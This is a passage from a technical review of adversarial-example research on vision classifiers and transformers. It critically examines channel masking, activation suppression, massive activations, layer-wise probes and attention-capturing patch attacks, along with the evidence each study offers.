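The regions consist of zeros and ones, so the norm is the square root of the number of positions that enter or leave the region. A channel whose region grows under attack can therefore have the same sensitivity *v*(*k*) as one whose region shrinks.

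Xu and colleagues tested whether sensitive channels tend to match concepts at four depths of ResNet-152, in layers with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels. At each depth, they compared the total concept score of the 10 to 100 most sensitive channels with that of equally many random channels from the same layer. In most cases, random channels had less than a 5% chance of doing as well. The link was strongest in the two deepest layers. However, a channel's score is its IoU averaged over all concepts, so a channel that overlaps slightly with many concepts can score higher than one that closely matches only lamps. The result therefore links sensitivity to overlap with labelled regions in general, but does not show that each sensitive channel has one clear meaning.

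Xu and colleagues also show how individual channels change when an attack switches the network's label from "table lamp" to "studio couch". Near the input, a channel that responds to orange becomes less active. In the last block, a lamp channel weakens and a sofa channel strengthens. When the label changes from "airliner" to "seashore", the airplane channel weakens and the beach channel strengthens, but an early channel for blue stays active, presumably because sky and sea are both blue. In these examples, suppression and promotion happen in separate channels, which the promotion-suppression ratio alone cannot show.

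### Ten channels out of 2,048

The masking test compared accuracy on 1,000 images attacked with PGD under three conditions: switching off ten sensitive, interpretable channels in the last convolutional layer, switching off ten random channels, and leaving the network unchanged. The table gives the accuracy in each case.

| Channels switched off | Clean images | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
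|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sensitive | 75.9% | 60.1% | 51.5% | 39.7% | 33.6% |
| Ten random | 77.0% | 40.5% | 28.7% | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| None | 78.2% | 41.7% | 31.0% | 18.8% | 15.7% |

The mask raises accuracy by 18 to 21 points at every number of steps. The gain is unlikely to be chance, since each accuracy figure has a standard error of at most 1.6 points with 1,000 images. But accuracy still falls as the attack gets longer. With the mask, accuracy after 50 steps is about the same as after 10 steps without it, and accuracy after 100 steps is about the same as after 20 without it. The mask therefore seems to make the attack roughly five times slower. The masked network's accuracy fell by 6.1 points between 50 and 100 steps, to 33.6%, and would probably fall further in a longer attack.

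The attack also looks mild. PGD at the standard limits on perturbation size usually makes an ordinary network get almost every image wrong, but this network still classified 41.7% of images correctly after ten steps. Xu and colleagues do not give the size limit for this test.

They also do not mention whether the attacker knew of the mask, which affects what the result means. If they computed the perturbations on the unmasked network and then showed the attacked images to the masked one, the recovery is good evidence that those perturbations worked partly through the ten channels. It does not show that the masked network is robust, because an attacker who knew of the mask could look for a perturbation that works through the other 2,038 channels. If they instead ran PGD on the masked network, the gain is real robustness against that attack, but it tells us less about how the original errors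 arose.

The paper is also unclear about how the masked channels were chosen. The main text proposes masking sensitive channels related to the attacker's target class, which a defender would not normally know. The appendix describes them only as the ten most sensitive interpretable channels. The random control could also be better. Sensitive channels, by definition, often become or stop being strongly active, whereas a random channel may do little on most images. A fairer comparison would use channels that are equally active but change less under attack.

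Attackers who adapt to a defence often defeat it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, although their inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. Methods that switch off activations have lost much of their accuracy in such tests. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, tested k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, and measured 50.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 16.7% under a 100-step attack that averages gradients. Another method drops activations at random, and its accuracy fell from 46.4% to 20.0% when the attack averaged over the randomness.

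### Do attacks wake up channels that are normally quiet?

Bai and colleagues wanted to suppress channels that contribute little to the right answer. They first compared the activations of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images in the last layer before the logits, which has 512 channels in both networks they used, ResNet-18 and VGG16. In ordinary networks, channel activations averaged over the image were higher for attacked images than for clean ones. The activity was also spread more evenly across channels. Channels that a class rarely activates became active much more often, and the channels it usually activates became active less often. They found a similar spread in ResNet-152 on 5,900 ImageNet photographs of dogs.

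Part of this spread could come from how active channels are counted. A channel counts as active if its average exceeds 1% of the highest average among the 512 channels. If an attack lowers that highest average, the threshold drops and more channels count as active even if their values stay the same. The pattern also appeared with thresholds of 0.5% and 5%, but those thresholds also fall when the highest average does.

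Adversarial training removed most of the difference in activation size by lowering the activations on attacked images. It also brought the activation frequencies closer together, but attacked images still activated many of the usually inactive channels.

In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) sorted the channels by their weight for the true class. The channel averages that make up the logit are never negative here, because the layer ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. An attack can therefore lower the true class's logit only by weakening channels with positive weights, strengthening channels with negative weights, or both. In an ordinary ResNet-18, attacked images showed both changes. In an adversarially trained one, about 150 channels towards the negative end were still clearly more active on attacked images. The direction of these changes follows from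 the weights, so only the number of channels involved is informative.

Suppose three channels have weights of 2, 1 and −1 for "cat", and a clean photograph of a cat gives them average activations of 3, 1 and 0.2. The "cat" logit is 6.8, ignoring any constant the last layer adds. An attack changes the averages to 2, 1 and 1.5, and the logit falls to 3.5. Switching off the third channel raises it to 5. But if that channel has a weight of 2 for "dog", switching it off for every image would make the network worse at recognising dogs. The choice of channels to switch off therefore has to depend on the class, which the network has not yet predicted.

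Both groups deal with this by adding a small classifier inside the network that makes a first guess. In Bai and colleagues' method, this module has a weight for every combination of channel and class. It multiplies each channel by its weight for the class that the module considers most likely:

$$\tilde f_k = M_{k,\hat y}\, f_k$$

Here *f*<sub>k</sub> is the feature map of channel *k*, *ŷ* is the module's guess and *M* is its table of weights. During training, the true class replaces the guess. The later layers then process the reweighted channels.

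Yan and colleagues compute each channel's relevance, which is how much a small increase in that channel would raise the sum of the logits for the module's two most likely classes. They then convert these values into multipliers that are never negative. They use two classes because an adversarially trained ResNet-18 ranks the true class first for 46.6% of attacked images but first or second for 71.7%. Using two classes instead of one raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 47.2% to 51.2%. Nearly on-off multipliers, which silence channels with negative relevance and leave the rest alone, raised accuracy from 46.6% to 49.9%. Multipliers graded by relevance raised it to 51.2%.

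### Attacking the first guess

The module gives the attacker a new target. Fooling it makes the network multiply its channels by the weights for a wrong class. Yan and colleagues tested both methods with attacks that put different emphasis on the final answer and on the modules. These are the accuracies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, with two modules in each network:

| What the attack aims at | Bai and colleagues' method | Yan and colleagues' method |
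|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 88.45% | 52.64% |
| Final answer and modules, weighted as in training | 49.76% | 51.23% |
| Both modules | 47.06% | 51.45% |
| First module only | 45.29% | 54.96% |
| Second module only | 87.87% | 52.30% |

Adversarial training without either method gives 46.62%. When the attack targets only the final answer, the network with Bai and colleagues' modules scores above its 86.73% accuracy on clean images, so the attack has clearly failed to find the weak point. This is probably because the module's choice of top class changes abruptly, which gives no useful gradient. PGD follows the gradient of the final loss, which contains no information about what would happen if the module picked another class.

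When Bai and colleagues attacked the final answer and the module together, they measured 48.88% accuracy under PGD, compared with 46.50% for adversarial training alone. Yan and colleagues measured a similar accuracy with the same weighting, but found that attacking only the first module removed the gain. Bai and colleagues still measured 47.99% when they attacked only the module. The two groups' results disagree, perhaps because most of the networks in the original paper had only one module.

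Some of the larger gains in the original paper shrink under AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues combined their method with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. This raised accuracy by 16 points under the C&W attack (from 50.90% to 67.17%), but by less than one point under AutoAttack (from 47.46% to 48.38%). For standard adversarial training, they report an AutoAttack gain of 2.8 points at the end of training, whereas Yan and colleagues found a loss of 1.3 points, using 2,000 images and a reduced version of AutoAttack.

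Yan and colleagues' own method did better in their tests, gaining 2.2 points under the reduced AutoAttack and 4.0 points under 100 steps of PGD. Both figures come from the end of training, when adversarially trained networks have often started to overfit. When each network is taken at its best point during training, the 4.0-point gain shrinks to 0.3. On a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, a gain of 4.4 points becomes a loss of 2.1. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from preventing overfitting, which stopping training earlier also does. The method also lowered accuracy with TRADES from 48.8% to 43.7%.

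### Later versions of the mask

*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) later applied the same idea to networks that had already finished adversarial training. The defence runs each image through the network twice. The first run predicts a class. The second keeps the channels in one late layer that matter most for that class and switches off almost all the others. One of the paper's two methods for finding the important channels is to switch off each channel in turn and measure how far the class's logit falls.

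Unlike Bai and colleagues, Kulkarni and Weng avoid the sudden jump. They weight the masks by the probabilities from the first run, so that a gradient can pass through the guess and the attacker can use it. They also average the first run over several noisy copies of the image, because the mask does not help if the first guess is wrong. On RobustBench's standard tests, the average gains were 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, 4.9 on CIFAR-100 and 2.8 on ImageNet. Under attacks they designed against the mask, the gain was about 1.5 points, far less than the 18 points in Xu and colleagues' test. The comparison is loose, though, because Kulkarni and Weng started from networks that were already robust.

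Kulkarni and Weng also compared successful and failed attacks on five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. In successful attacks, the channels important for the true class became less active, those important for the wrong class became more active, and the others hardly changed. This is almost inevitable if importance means effect on the logit, since an attack succeeds only when a wrong class's logit overtakes the true class's. The failed attacks are more informative. They reduced activations in all groups of channels, including those important for the true class, so a drop in those channels is not enough to cause an error. The successful attacks differed by raising activations in the channels important for the wrong class.

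Other researchers adjust the affected activations instead of switching them off. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) proposes training the most sensitive neurons to respond more similarly to clean and attacked images, and reports that ordinary adversarial training also makes neurons less sensitive. *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) argues that silencing activations discards useful information. In its method, one small network separates activations that support the right answer from those that lead to errors, and another adds a learned correction to the second group. In one image of a horse, the first group highlights a leg, and the corrected activations also highlight the body.

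Kim and colleagues report that their method makes networks more robust than methods that only switch activations off. Their largest gain over adversarial training alone was 8.57 points, for VGG16 trained with TRADES on photographs of house numbers and attacked with 20-step PGD. The method adds several convolutional layers, so some of the improvement may come from the larger network. Still, if a correction can recover the right class from activations that an attack has disturbed, the attack has not erased all the information in them.

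### Massive activations

In the experiments so far, researchers removed activations that seemed to help the attacker. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) instead removed massive activations, which they believe protect the network. These are a handful of values that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Mingjie Sun and colleagues described them in large language models in 2024. Fahradyan and colleagues found them in other networks too, with values of around 15,000 in a ResNet-18, 6,000 in a small GPT-style language model and 2,000 in a small vision transformer.

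Their explanation starts from the ReLU. A neuron with weights *w* and constant *b* computes *w·x* + *b* and outputs this value if it is positive and zero otherwise. The points where *w·x* + *b* = 0 form a boundary between the neuron's "on" and "off" states. As long as no neuron crosses its boundary, the whole network is a linear function of its input, plus a constant. The distance from an internal representation *x* to a neuron's boundary is

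$$\mathrm{dist}=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

A neuron that computes 3*a* + 4*b* − 2 from two inputs, *a* and *b*, has a weight vector of length 5. If both inputs are 1, the neuron's value is 5 and its distance to the boundary where it switches off is 1. If *a* is 1,000 instead, the value is 3,002 and the distance is about 600, so a small perturbation can no longer switch the neuron off.

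Fahradyan and colleagues generalise this to a whole layer. Let *x*<sub>k</sub> be the massive value, and suppose that all the other values together have a length of less than η|*x*<sub>k</sub>|, where η is a number between 0 and 1. Then

$$\mathrm{dist}\;\ge\;\frac{|x_k|\left(|w_k|-\eta\lVert w_{-k}\rVert\right)-|b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where *w*<sub>k</sub> is the neuron's weight for the massive value and *w*<sub>−k</sub> contains its other weights. If the bracket is positive, a large enough *x*<sub>k</sub> makes the distance as large as one likes.

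The bracket has to be positive for every neuron, which is a demanding condition. Suppose a layer has 200 inputs and a neuron's weights are all the same size. The other 199 weights then have a combined length about 14 times that of *w*<sub>k</sub>, so the massive value has to be more than 14 times as large as the combined length of all the other values. The guarantee fails if any neuron gives the massive value zero weight. The required size also grows exponentially with the number of layers, because a perturbation can grow in each one. The proof covers fully connected networks with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and so carry a massive value forward. It does not cover attention or normalisation.

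The transformers in these experiments normalise each token's values, rescaling them to a standard spread, before the layers that contain the nonlinearities. A massive value therefore cannot move the representation arbitrarily far from a boundary, but it can shrink the other values. If 199 of 200 values are 1 or −1 and the other is 1,000, normalisation divides them all by about 70, along with any small perturbation of the ordinary values. This shrinking might also protect the network, but by a different mechanism from the one in the proof.

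Even where the proof applies, being far from the boundaries doesn't make a network robust. The linear unit with 150,528 inputs has no boundaries, but changing every input by one brightness step can shift its output by 5.9. The distance to the boundaries determines how far an input can move before the network stops being linear, but the network's vulnerability also depends on how steep the linear function is. Fahradyan and colleagues prove only the part about boundaries, and they link boundaries to robustness by experiment.

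### What zeroing them does

Fahradyan and colleagues measure how many boundaries lie near an input with a quantity called local complexity. To compute it, they place 24 points close to the input, two along each of 12 directions, pass them through the network, and count the neurons that are on for some of the points and off for others. Ahmed Imtiaz Humayun and colleagues, who introduced the measure in 2024, had found that as local complexity falls, networks can become more robust, long after their accuracy on clean images has levelled off. Fahradyan and colleagues found that massive activations grow during the same period in a fully connected network, a ResNet-18, two vision transformers, the small GPT and two sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training.

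These networks are not robust by the standards of adversarial training. For the ResNet-18 and the vision transformers, the attack could change each value by at most 0.0025. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than one brightness step and about a twelfth of the usual CIFAR-10 limit. The ResNet-18 also had no batch normalisation, a standard component of such networks, because batch normalisation prevents the late rise in robustness. In the language models, the attack changes the vectors that represent the tokens, which nobody could do by typing different text.

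Many things change together during training, so the timing alone is weak evidence of a cause. Fahradyan and colleagues therefore set the largest activations to zero in three trained networks. They counted the predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they are correct:

| Network | Activations zeroed | Accuracy without attack | Predictions unchanged by attack | Local complexity |
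|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT Tiny) | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| | Largest 4 | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| | Random 4 | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| Small GPT | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| | Largest 4 | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| | Random 4 | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483 |
| | Largest 6 | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,256 |
| | Random 6 | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,518 |

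Zeroing the largest values increased local complexity in all three networks, as expected from the geometric argument. It also made the networks' predictions much less stable, especially the GPT's. The Pythia result adds little, because the attack already changed more than 93% of Pythia's predictions before any values were zeroed.

But the intervention damages the networks. The GPT's accuracy without any attack falls from 63% to 26%. The top answer's lead over the next one has probably also shrunk a lot, so even a weak perturbation could change the answer, wherever the boundaries are. Counting unchanged predictions instead of correct ones doesn't solve this problem.

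The random control does not solve this problem either, because zeroing an ordinary value is a tiny change compared with zeroing a value in the thousands. In a network with normalisation, removing the massive value also makes all the other values larger, by a factor of about 70 in the example above, so the later layers receive inputs unlike any they received in training. A fairer control would zero enough ordinary values to reduce the vision transformer's accuracy to 59%, and check whether its predictions are as unstable as they are without the massive values.

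Sun and colleagues' earlier work suggests another explanation for the damage. They found that language models get much worse when massive activations are set to zero but hardly change when each is set to its average over many inputs. A massive activation that is nearly the same for every input acts like a constant added to each neuron in the next layer. Zeroing it removes an input that the next layer needs, which would hurt the network with or without an attack. The two explanations are hard to separate because a large constant also keeps neurons far from their boundaries, which fits the geometric argument.

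However, the values vary in some networks. In a fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits, Fahradyan and colleagues found that the positions of large activations differed between digits but were the same across images of the same digit. Zeroing the largest activation in this network may remove evidence about which digit the image shows.

Silencing activations had opposite effects in Xu and colleagues' network and in these transformers, but the results are compatible because the two studies used different criteria to select activations. Xu and colleagues removed channels whose strongly active regions change a lot under attack. A massive activation that stays almost constant would rank low on that measure, however large it is. The two sets of activations might overlap in a ResNet, since its massive activations sit in particular channels, but neither paper tests this.

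## At what depth does a perturbed image stop looking like its true class?

An attacked image looks almost identical to the original, but the network classifies it differently. To find out where the two diverge, researchers run both through the network and compare their activations layer by layer. In most of these comparisons, the two diverge in the late layers. In the early and middle layers, the activations for an attacked picture of a dog still resemble those for other dogs, although the early layers may still contribute to the error.

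### How large is the change, and which class does it point to?

The first comparisons measured only the size of the change. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, computed it for each layer *l* as

$$E_l = \frac{\lVert f_l(x') - f_l(x)\rVert}{\lVert f_l(x)\rVert}$$

where *f*<sub>l</sub>(*x*) contains the layer's activations for the clean image, *x′* is the altered image, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute values. Averaged over 30 images in Inception-v3, adversarial perturbations grew as they passed through the network and ended up much larger than random noise did.

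Even the part of a perturbation left after cleaning can grow in this way. Liao and colleagues trained a network to clean images before classification. On attacks of up to 16 brightness steps, it cut the average pixel error by more than 60%, but accuracy stayed at about 14% because the remaining perturbation grew almost as large by the last layer as the full one. A second cleaning network, trained to restore the logits instead of the pixels, raised accuracy to 69.2%, even though its cleaned images differed more from the originals than the attacked images did. The attacks were not designed to defeat either cleaning network.

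Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, found similar noise in pictures of feature maps. When an attack made ResNet-50 classify a digital clock as a "space heater", a channel in the middle of the network became active in irrelevant parts of the image. They added filters inside an adversarially trained ResNet-152 to remove such noise, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 52.5% to 55.7%. They warned that the noise is hard to compare between networks, because adding a filter changes the scale of all the features.

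Activations can change a lot without resembling those of another class, so later studies examined which class each layer's activations indicate. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced a common tool for this, the linear probe. Researchers freeze the network, train a linear classifier to predict the class from one layer's activations on clean images, and then test the classifier on attacked images.

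### Convolutional networks

*Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper, reports that the intermediate layers of ResNet-152 networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 still largely reflect the original class when the output is wrong. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tested this by training a probe on every layer and making 128 targeted attacks on the final output, at the usual limit of 8/255. The attacks reduced the probes' accuracy only slightly until the very last layers, which were also the only ones where the probability of the attacker's target class rose. The paper plots the results for each layer but doesn't list the values.

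Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, report results for two smaller networks. At each residual block, they averaged the activations of each class's training images and assigned a test image to the class with the most similar average, rather than training probes. Under attack, an ordinary ResNet-20 correctly classified 4.91% of CIFAR-10 test images. A vote among blocks 2, 3 and 4 of its nine blocks raised accuracy to 44.17%. In a ResNet-18, a vote among the same three blocks raised accuracy from 4.9% to 46.1%.

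These gains are large, but more than half of the attacked images still got a wrong answer. Some of those errors have little to do with the attack, because earlier layers are worse at classifying clean images too. Sun and colleagues also used the vote only for images that a detector flagged as attacked, and the detector missed about one attacked image in five. On the other hand, they chose the three blocks because these did best on attacked images, so the result looks somewhat better than it would on new data.

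Other work supports this. *FACM* (2022) used classifiers on intermediate layers to correct a network's wrong outputs. *Analysing adversarial attacks with linear probing* trained probes to detect simple concepts, such as colour, in CLIP-based classifiers and found that attacks changed the probes' predictions only in the later layers.

### Attacking one layer at a time

Fort and Lakshminarayanan then attacked the probes directly, making 512 attacks at each of several depths, including layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53. Accuracy fell to zero at the attacked layer, so intermediate layers are not hard to fool. But attacks on early, middle or late layers mainly affected probes in the same part of the network.

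The later layers' recovery is odd because they compute everything from the activations that the attack altered. This is probably because a probe is a separate classifier that the network never uses. An attack on the probe only needs to move the activations in directions that affect the probe's output, and those changes may have little effect on the next layers.

The separation between layers isn't always so clean. *LAFEAT* attacked the 17th convolutional layer of an ordinary WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. This scrambled features throughout the network, including those before that layer, and made the final output wrong. The two studies used different networks, and *LAFEAT* compared the activity of the strongest channels while Fort and Lakshminarayanan compared the accuracy of probes. A probe can still find the right class in a layer whose activity has changed a great deal, but that doesn't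 explain why the final output was wrong in one study and mostly stayed correct in the other.

### Vision transformers

For transformers, the most detailed measurements come from Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*. They attacked 500 ImageNet photographs so that the final class token of a 12-layer ViT-Base came to resemble that of an image from another class. They then compared clean and attacked tokens by cosine similarity:

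$$\mathrm{sim}(z, z') = \frac{z\cdot z'}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z'\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Even at a similarity of 0.8, the attacked vector differs from the clean one by at least 60% of the clean vector's length.

In layers 0 to 2, between 80% and 100% of the attacked patch tokens had a similarity of 0.8 or more to their clean versions. The clean and attacked tokens moved apart gradually in layers 3 to 8 and sharply in layers 9 to 11, where the class token also came to resemble the target's. The attack is designed to produce this resemblance at the end of the network, so only its late appearance is informative. Even the late appearance is partly expected, because the class token starts as the same vector for every image and has collected little information in the first layers.

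Islam and colleagues also compared the parts of each layer. After attention mixes the tokens, a small fully connected network called the MLP processes each token separately. Islam and colleagues found that the MLP outputs diverged first, in the middle layers, and call them the most susceptible part. In layers 9 to 11, however, the divergence was especially large in the attention outputs.

The sums formed by the residual connections stayed more similar, even late in the network. Islam and colleagues suggest that these connections preserve some of the original input. Massive activations could also keep the measured similarity high. If one of a token's 200 values is 1,000 and the rest are 1 or −1, reversing the sign of all the others gives a token whose cosine similarity to the original is still 0.9996. Comparing the tokens without their largest values would show how much those values raise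 the similarity.

### What counts as an "adversarial neuron"?

To find the neurons responsible, Islam and colleagues estimated each neuron's contribution to the output by multiplying its activation by its gradient. The gradient is the effect of a small change in the neuron on the output. If the activation is 2 and the gradient is −0.5, the product is −1, so switching the neuron off should raise the output by about 1. They ranked the neurons by the absolute size of this product, once for the clean image and once for the attacked one, and took a top fraction of each ranking, such as 2%. "Adversarial neurons" are those in the top group for the attacked image only. With the 2% cutoff, their share of the top neurons was low in layers 0 to 2, peaked at 60–70% in the later layers and then dropped sharply at the end.

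This definition relies on an estimate that is exact only if the output changes in proportion to the activation all the way down to zero. It leaves out a neuron that matters for both images but pushes the output in opposite directions, and it includes one that moves from just below the cutoff to just above it. The method also treats newly important neurons as a sign of attack, although some of them may respond to the target class. If an attack makes the network classify a spaniel as a bullfrog, neurons that are important for any real photograph of a bullfrog will appear on the list. Removing neurons that are also important for clean images of the target class would separate the two groups, but Islam and colleagues do not report doing so.

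They tested the neurons by multiplying their activations by a factor such as 0.1. On the ImageNet images, this raised ViT-Base's accuracy from 0% to 71.6% under the attack on the class token and from 11.7% to 71.3% under 100 steps of PGD, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 88.0% to 85.7%. The smaller ViT-S recovered only to 24.0% under the class-token attack.

When Islam and colleagues damped adversarial neurons in layer 0 alone, accuracy was already high, and adding later layers changed little. When they started from the last layer and worked backwards, accuracy stayed near zero until they reached layer 3. The intervention therefore worked best in the early layers, where the measured differences were smallest.

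This is a good reason to doubt that the early layers are unaffected, but it does not prove that those neurons caused the errors. Islam and colleagues do not report attacking the damped network directly or damping randomly chosen neurons as a control. Many kinds of disturbance can stop a perturbation fitted to one network from working. In their comparison, a defence that adds random noise to the image, without identifying any neurons, restored accuracy to about 46% under both attacks.

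### When does the right answer appear?

Researchers can also apply the network's final classifier to the class token at every layer and record where the correct class first scores highest. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, testing ViT-B/16 before and after fine-tuning it on damaged images. Despite the title, they used Gaussian blur or random noise rather than perturbations chosen by an attacker, so the study does not show how the network processes adversarial examples.

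After fine-tuning, the correct class appeared in an earlier layer on average, and the shift was larger for blur than for noise. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. Training on blur hardly helped with noise, and vice versa. The method may place the class's first appearance too late in the network, because the final classifier was trained only on the last layer's output. A probe trained on an earlier layer might detect the class there.

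In both convolutional networks and vision transformers, then, attacks on the output seem to leave activations close to those for the original image from the early layers through much of the network's depth. The comparison is loose because the ResNet evidence comes mainly from classifiers on small CIFAR-10 images, while the transformer evidence comes from cosine similarity on ImageNet. A fairer comparison would run the same attack and train the same probes on both kinds of network.

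### Are the early layers robust?

Whatever changes the network's answer has to pass through the early layers. In a ResNet, each block works only from the output of the block before it, so replacing the attacked activations after the first block with the clean ones would make everything downstream clean too. The early layers can still seem to resist the attack, with only the last ones failing, because an attack on the output is not optimized to fool a probe on layer 10. It need not disturb that layer more than changing the output requires.

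Both kinds of measurement can miss a change in an early layer that causes a visible error only in later layers. Suppose the early layer has two activations, *a* and *b*, and *b* hardly varies between ordinary photographs. A probe trained on those photographs learns to output "dog" when *a* is positive, while the later layers output "dog" when *a* + 20*b* is positive. A clean photograph of a dog gives *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and an attack moves *b* to −0.1. The probe still outputs "dog", and the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked activations is 0.995, but the later layers compute 1 − 2 = −1 and misclassify the image.

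Retraining experiments also suggest that the early layers matter. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, took ordinary VGG and ResNet classifiers, reset some of their layers, and retrained only those layers on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, retraining the early layers made the networks much more robust, but retraining only the late layers did not. In ResNet-18, most of the gain came from the first seven layers. Conversely, retraining just the first two of six sections of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness. On ImageNet, the middle sections mattered as well. Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow, in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, similarly found that every layer of an adversarially trained network contributes to its robustness, with earlier layers contributing more.

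Siddiqui and Breuel also compared the activations of clean and attacked images directly, by projecting them onto two-dimensional maps. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the two groups already differed substantially after the first block, and they hardly overlapped after the fourth. This is consistent with the probe results, because activations can be recognisably abnormal and still indicate the right class.

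If the layers were robust separately, a classifier that combined them should be hard to fool. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested this on a ResNet-152 and a ViT-B/16. When they averaged the logits of all the probes and attacked the average, accuracy fell to zero at a perturbation limit of about 3/255, roughly the same limit as for the last layer alone. A more elaborate combination that prevents any single layer from dominating kept some accuracy at 5/255.

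They then built a full defence by adding noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and retraining the network on them. It seemed to be about as robust as the best adversarially trained classifiers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained their own copies of the defence with the official code and attacked 100 test images. AutoAttack left 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues then computed perturbations against a version that averaged the layers' logits, averaging the gradients over the random noise, and tested the resulting images on the real defence. Accuracy fell to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. A single perturbation within the usual 8/255 limit can therefore mislead enough layers at once to change the defence's prediction, if the attacker targets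 all of them.

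## How can one small patch capture a vision transformer's attention?

A patch initially has much less influence over a vision transformer than a perturbation of the whole image. If a 16-by-16-pixel patch exactly fills one of the squares into which the network divides its input, it changes only one of the 197 tokens that enter the first layer. Only attention moves information between tokens, so the patch has to act through attention to affect the class token and, through it, the network's answer.

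In each attention head, the patch can affect a token's update through its own value or through the attention weights. Suppose every token has a weight of 0.5% and the patch changes one entry of its value by 10. The same entry in every token's update then changes by only 0.05. The attacker can't make up for this with an enormous value, because vision transformers normalise each token before attention. If the patch's weight were 94%, the same change would shift that entry of the update by 9.4, and the rest of the image would supply only 6% of the update. Lovisotto and colleagues worked out how a patch can reach such weights and built Attention-Fool, an attack that targets them directly.

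### From scores to weights

Suppose that the patch's key has a score (the scaled dot product of query and key) of *s* with some query, and that the other 196 keys have a score of 0. After the softmax, the patch's weight is

$$a = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+196}$$

The weight is 0.5% at a score of 0, 43% at 5 and 94% at 8. Raising the score from 5 to 6 adds 24 percentage points, while raising it from 0 to 1 adds less than one.

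This calculation covers a single query. Each token has its own query and row of attention weights, so to capture attention across the whole image, a patch's key must score highly with nearly all 197 queries.

### Moving one key towards the queries

Lovisotto and colleagues found that in trained transformers the queries can form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. All the queries then lie in roughly the same direction from the keys, so moving a single key that way raises its score with all of them. If the queries pointed in all directions, moving a key closer to some would take it further from others, and no key could raise its score with every query.

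They studied the effect in an artificial attention layer. Each token is a list of *d* random numbers with mean μ and variance 1. To get a query, the layer multiplies the token by −*w*, and to get a key, it multiplies the token by *w*. The queries therefore centre on −*w*μ and the keys on *w*μ. The attacker can change only one token, by at most ε per entry, and succeeds if at least 95% of the queries give that token a weight of 0.99 or more. When μ is positive, subtracting ε from every entry moves the token's key towards the queries. Its score with query *j* then rises by

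$$\Delta s_j = \frac{w^2\epsilon}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{k=1}^{d} X_{jk} \;\approx\; w^2\,\epsilon\,\mu\,\sqrt{d}$$

where *X*<sub>jk</sub> is entry *k* of token *j*. With 64 entries and *w*, μ and ε all equal to 1, the typical rise is 8. If all the scores started out equal, that would be enough to take the token's weight from 0.5% to 94%.

The formula contains the three conditions that Lovisotto and colleagues identified by experiment. Large projection weights help the attacker, and *w* is squared because it scales both queries and keys. More dimensions help because small changes in many entries add up, as they did in the linear unit with 150,528 inputs. Off-centre inputs (a μ far from zero) separate the two clusters. If μ were 0, the sum would be positive for about half the queries and negative for the rest, so the same move would raise some scores and lower others.

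### Do trained transformers meet the conditions?

Keys are high-dimensional by design, with 64 entries each in every head of ViT-B. Lovisotto and colleagues computed the largest singular value of the product of the query and key projection matrices, which is the most the product can stretch any vector. In ViT-B's first layer, this value is 0.80 at random initialisation and 60.96 after training. In the trained model it falls to 4.83 by the sixth layer, still several times the value at initialisation.

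The argument for off-centre inputs is less direct. The normalisation step before attention usually ends by adding a learned constant, which can move the mean away from zero. Separate constants for queries and keys have a similar effect. Lovisotto and colleagues also plotted the queries and keys of real images and found distinct clusters, with the patch's key moved towards the queries. But for each layer they chose a head in which attention had changed a lot, so other heads may look different.

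The singular values do not predict which model is easier to fool. DeiT-B has the same architecture as ViT-B but a different training recipe. Its first-layer value is 175.28, almost three times ViT-B's, yet it resists the patch better. A large singular value means that some direction gets stretched a lot, but the patch must also be able to push its token in that direction, and the other attention scores may be large too.

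### Why ordinary attacks mostly work through the values

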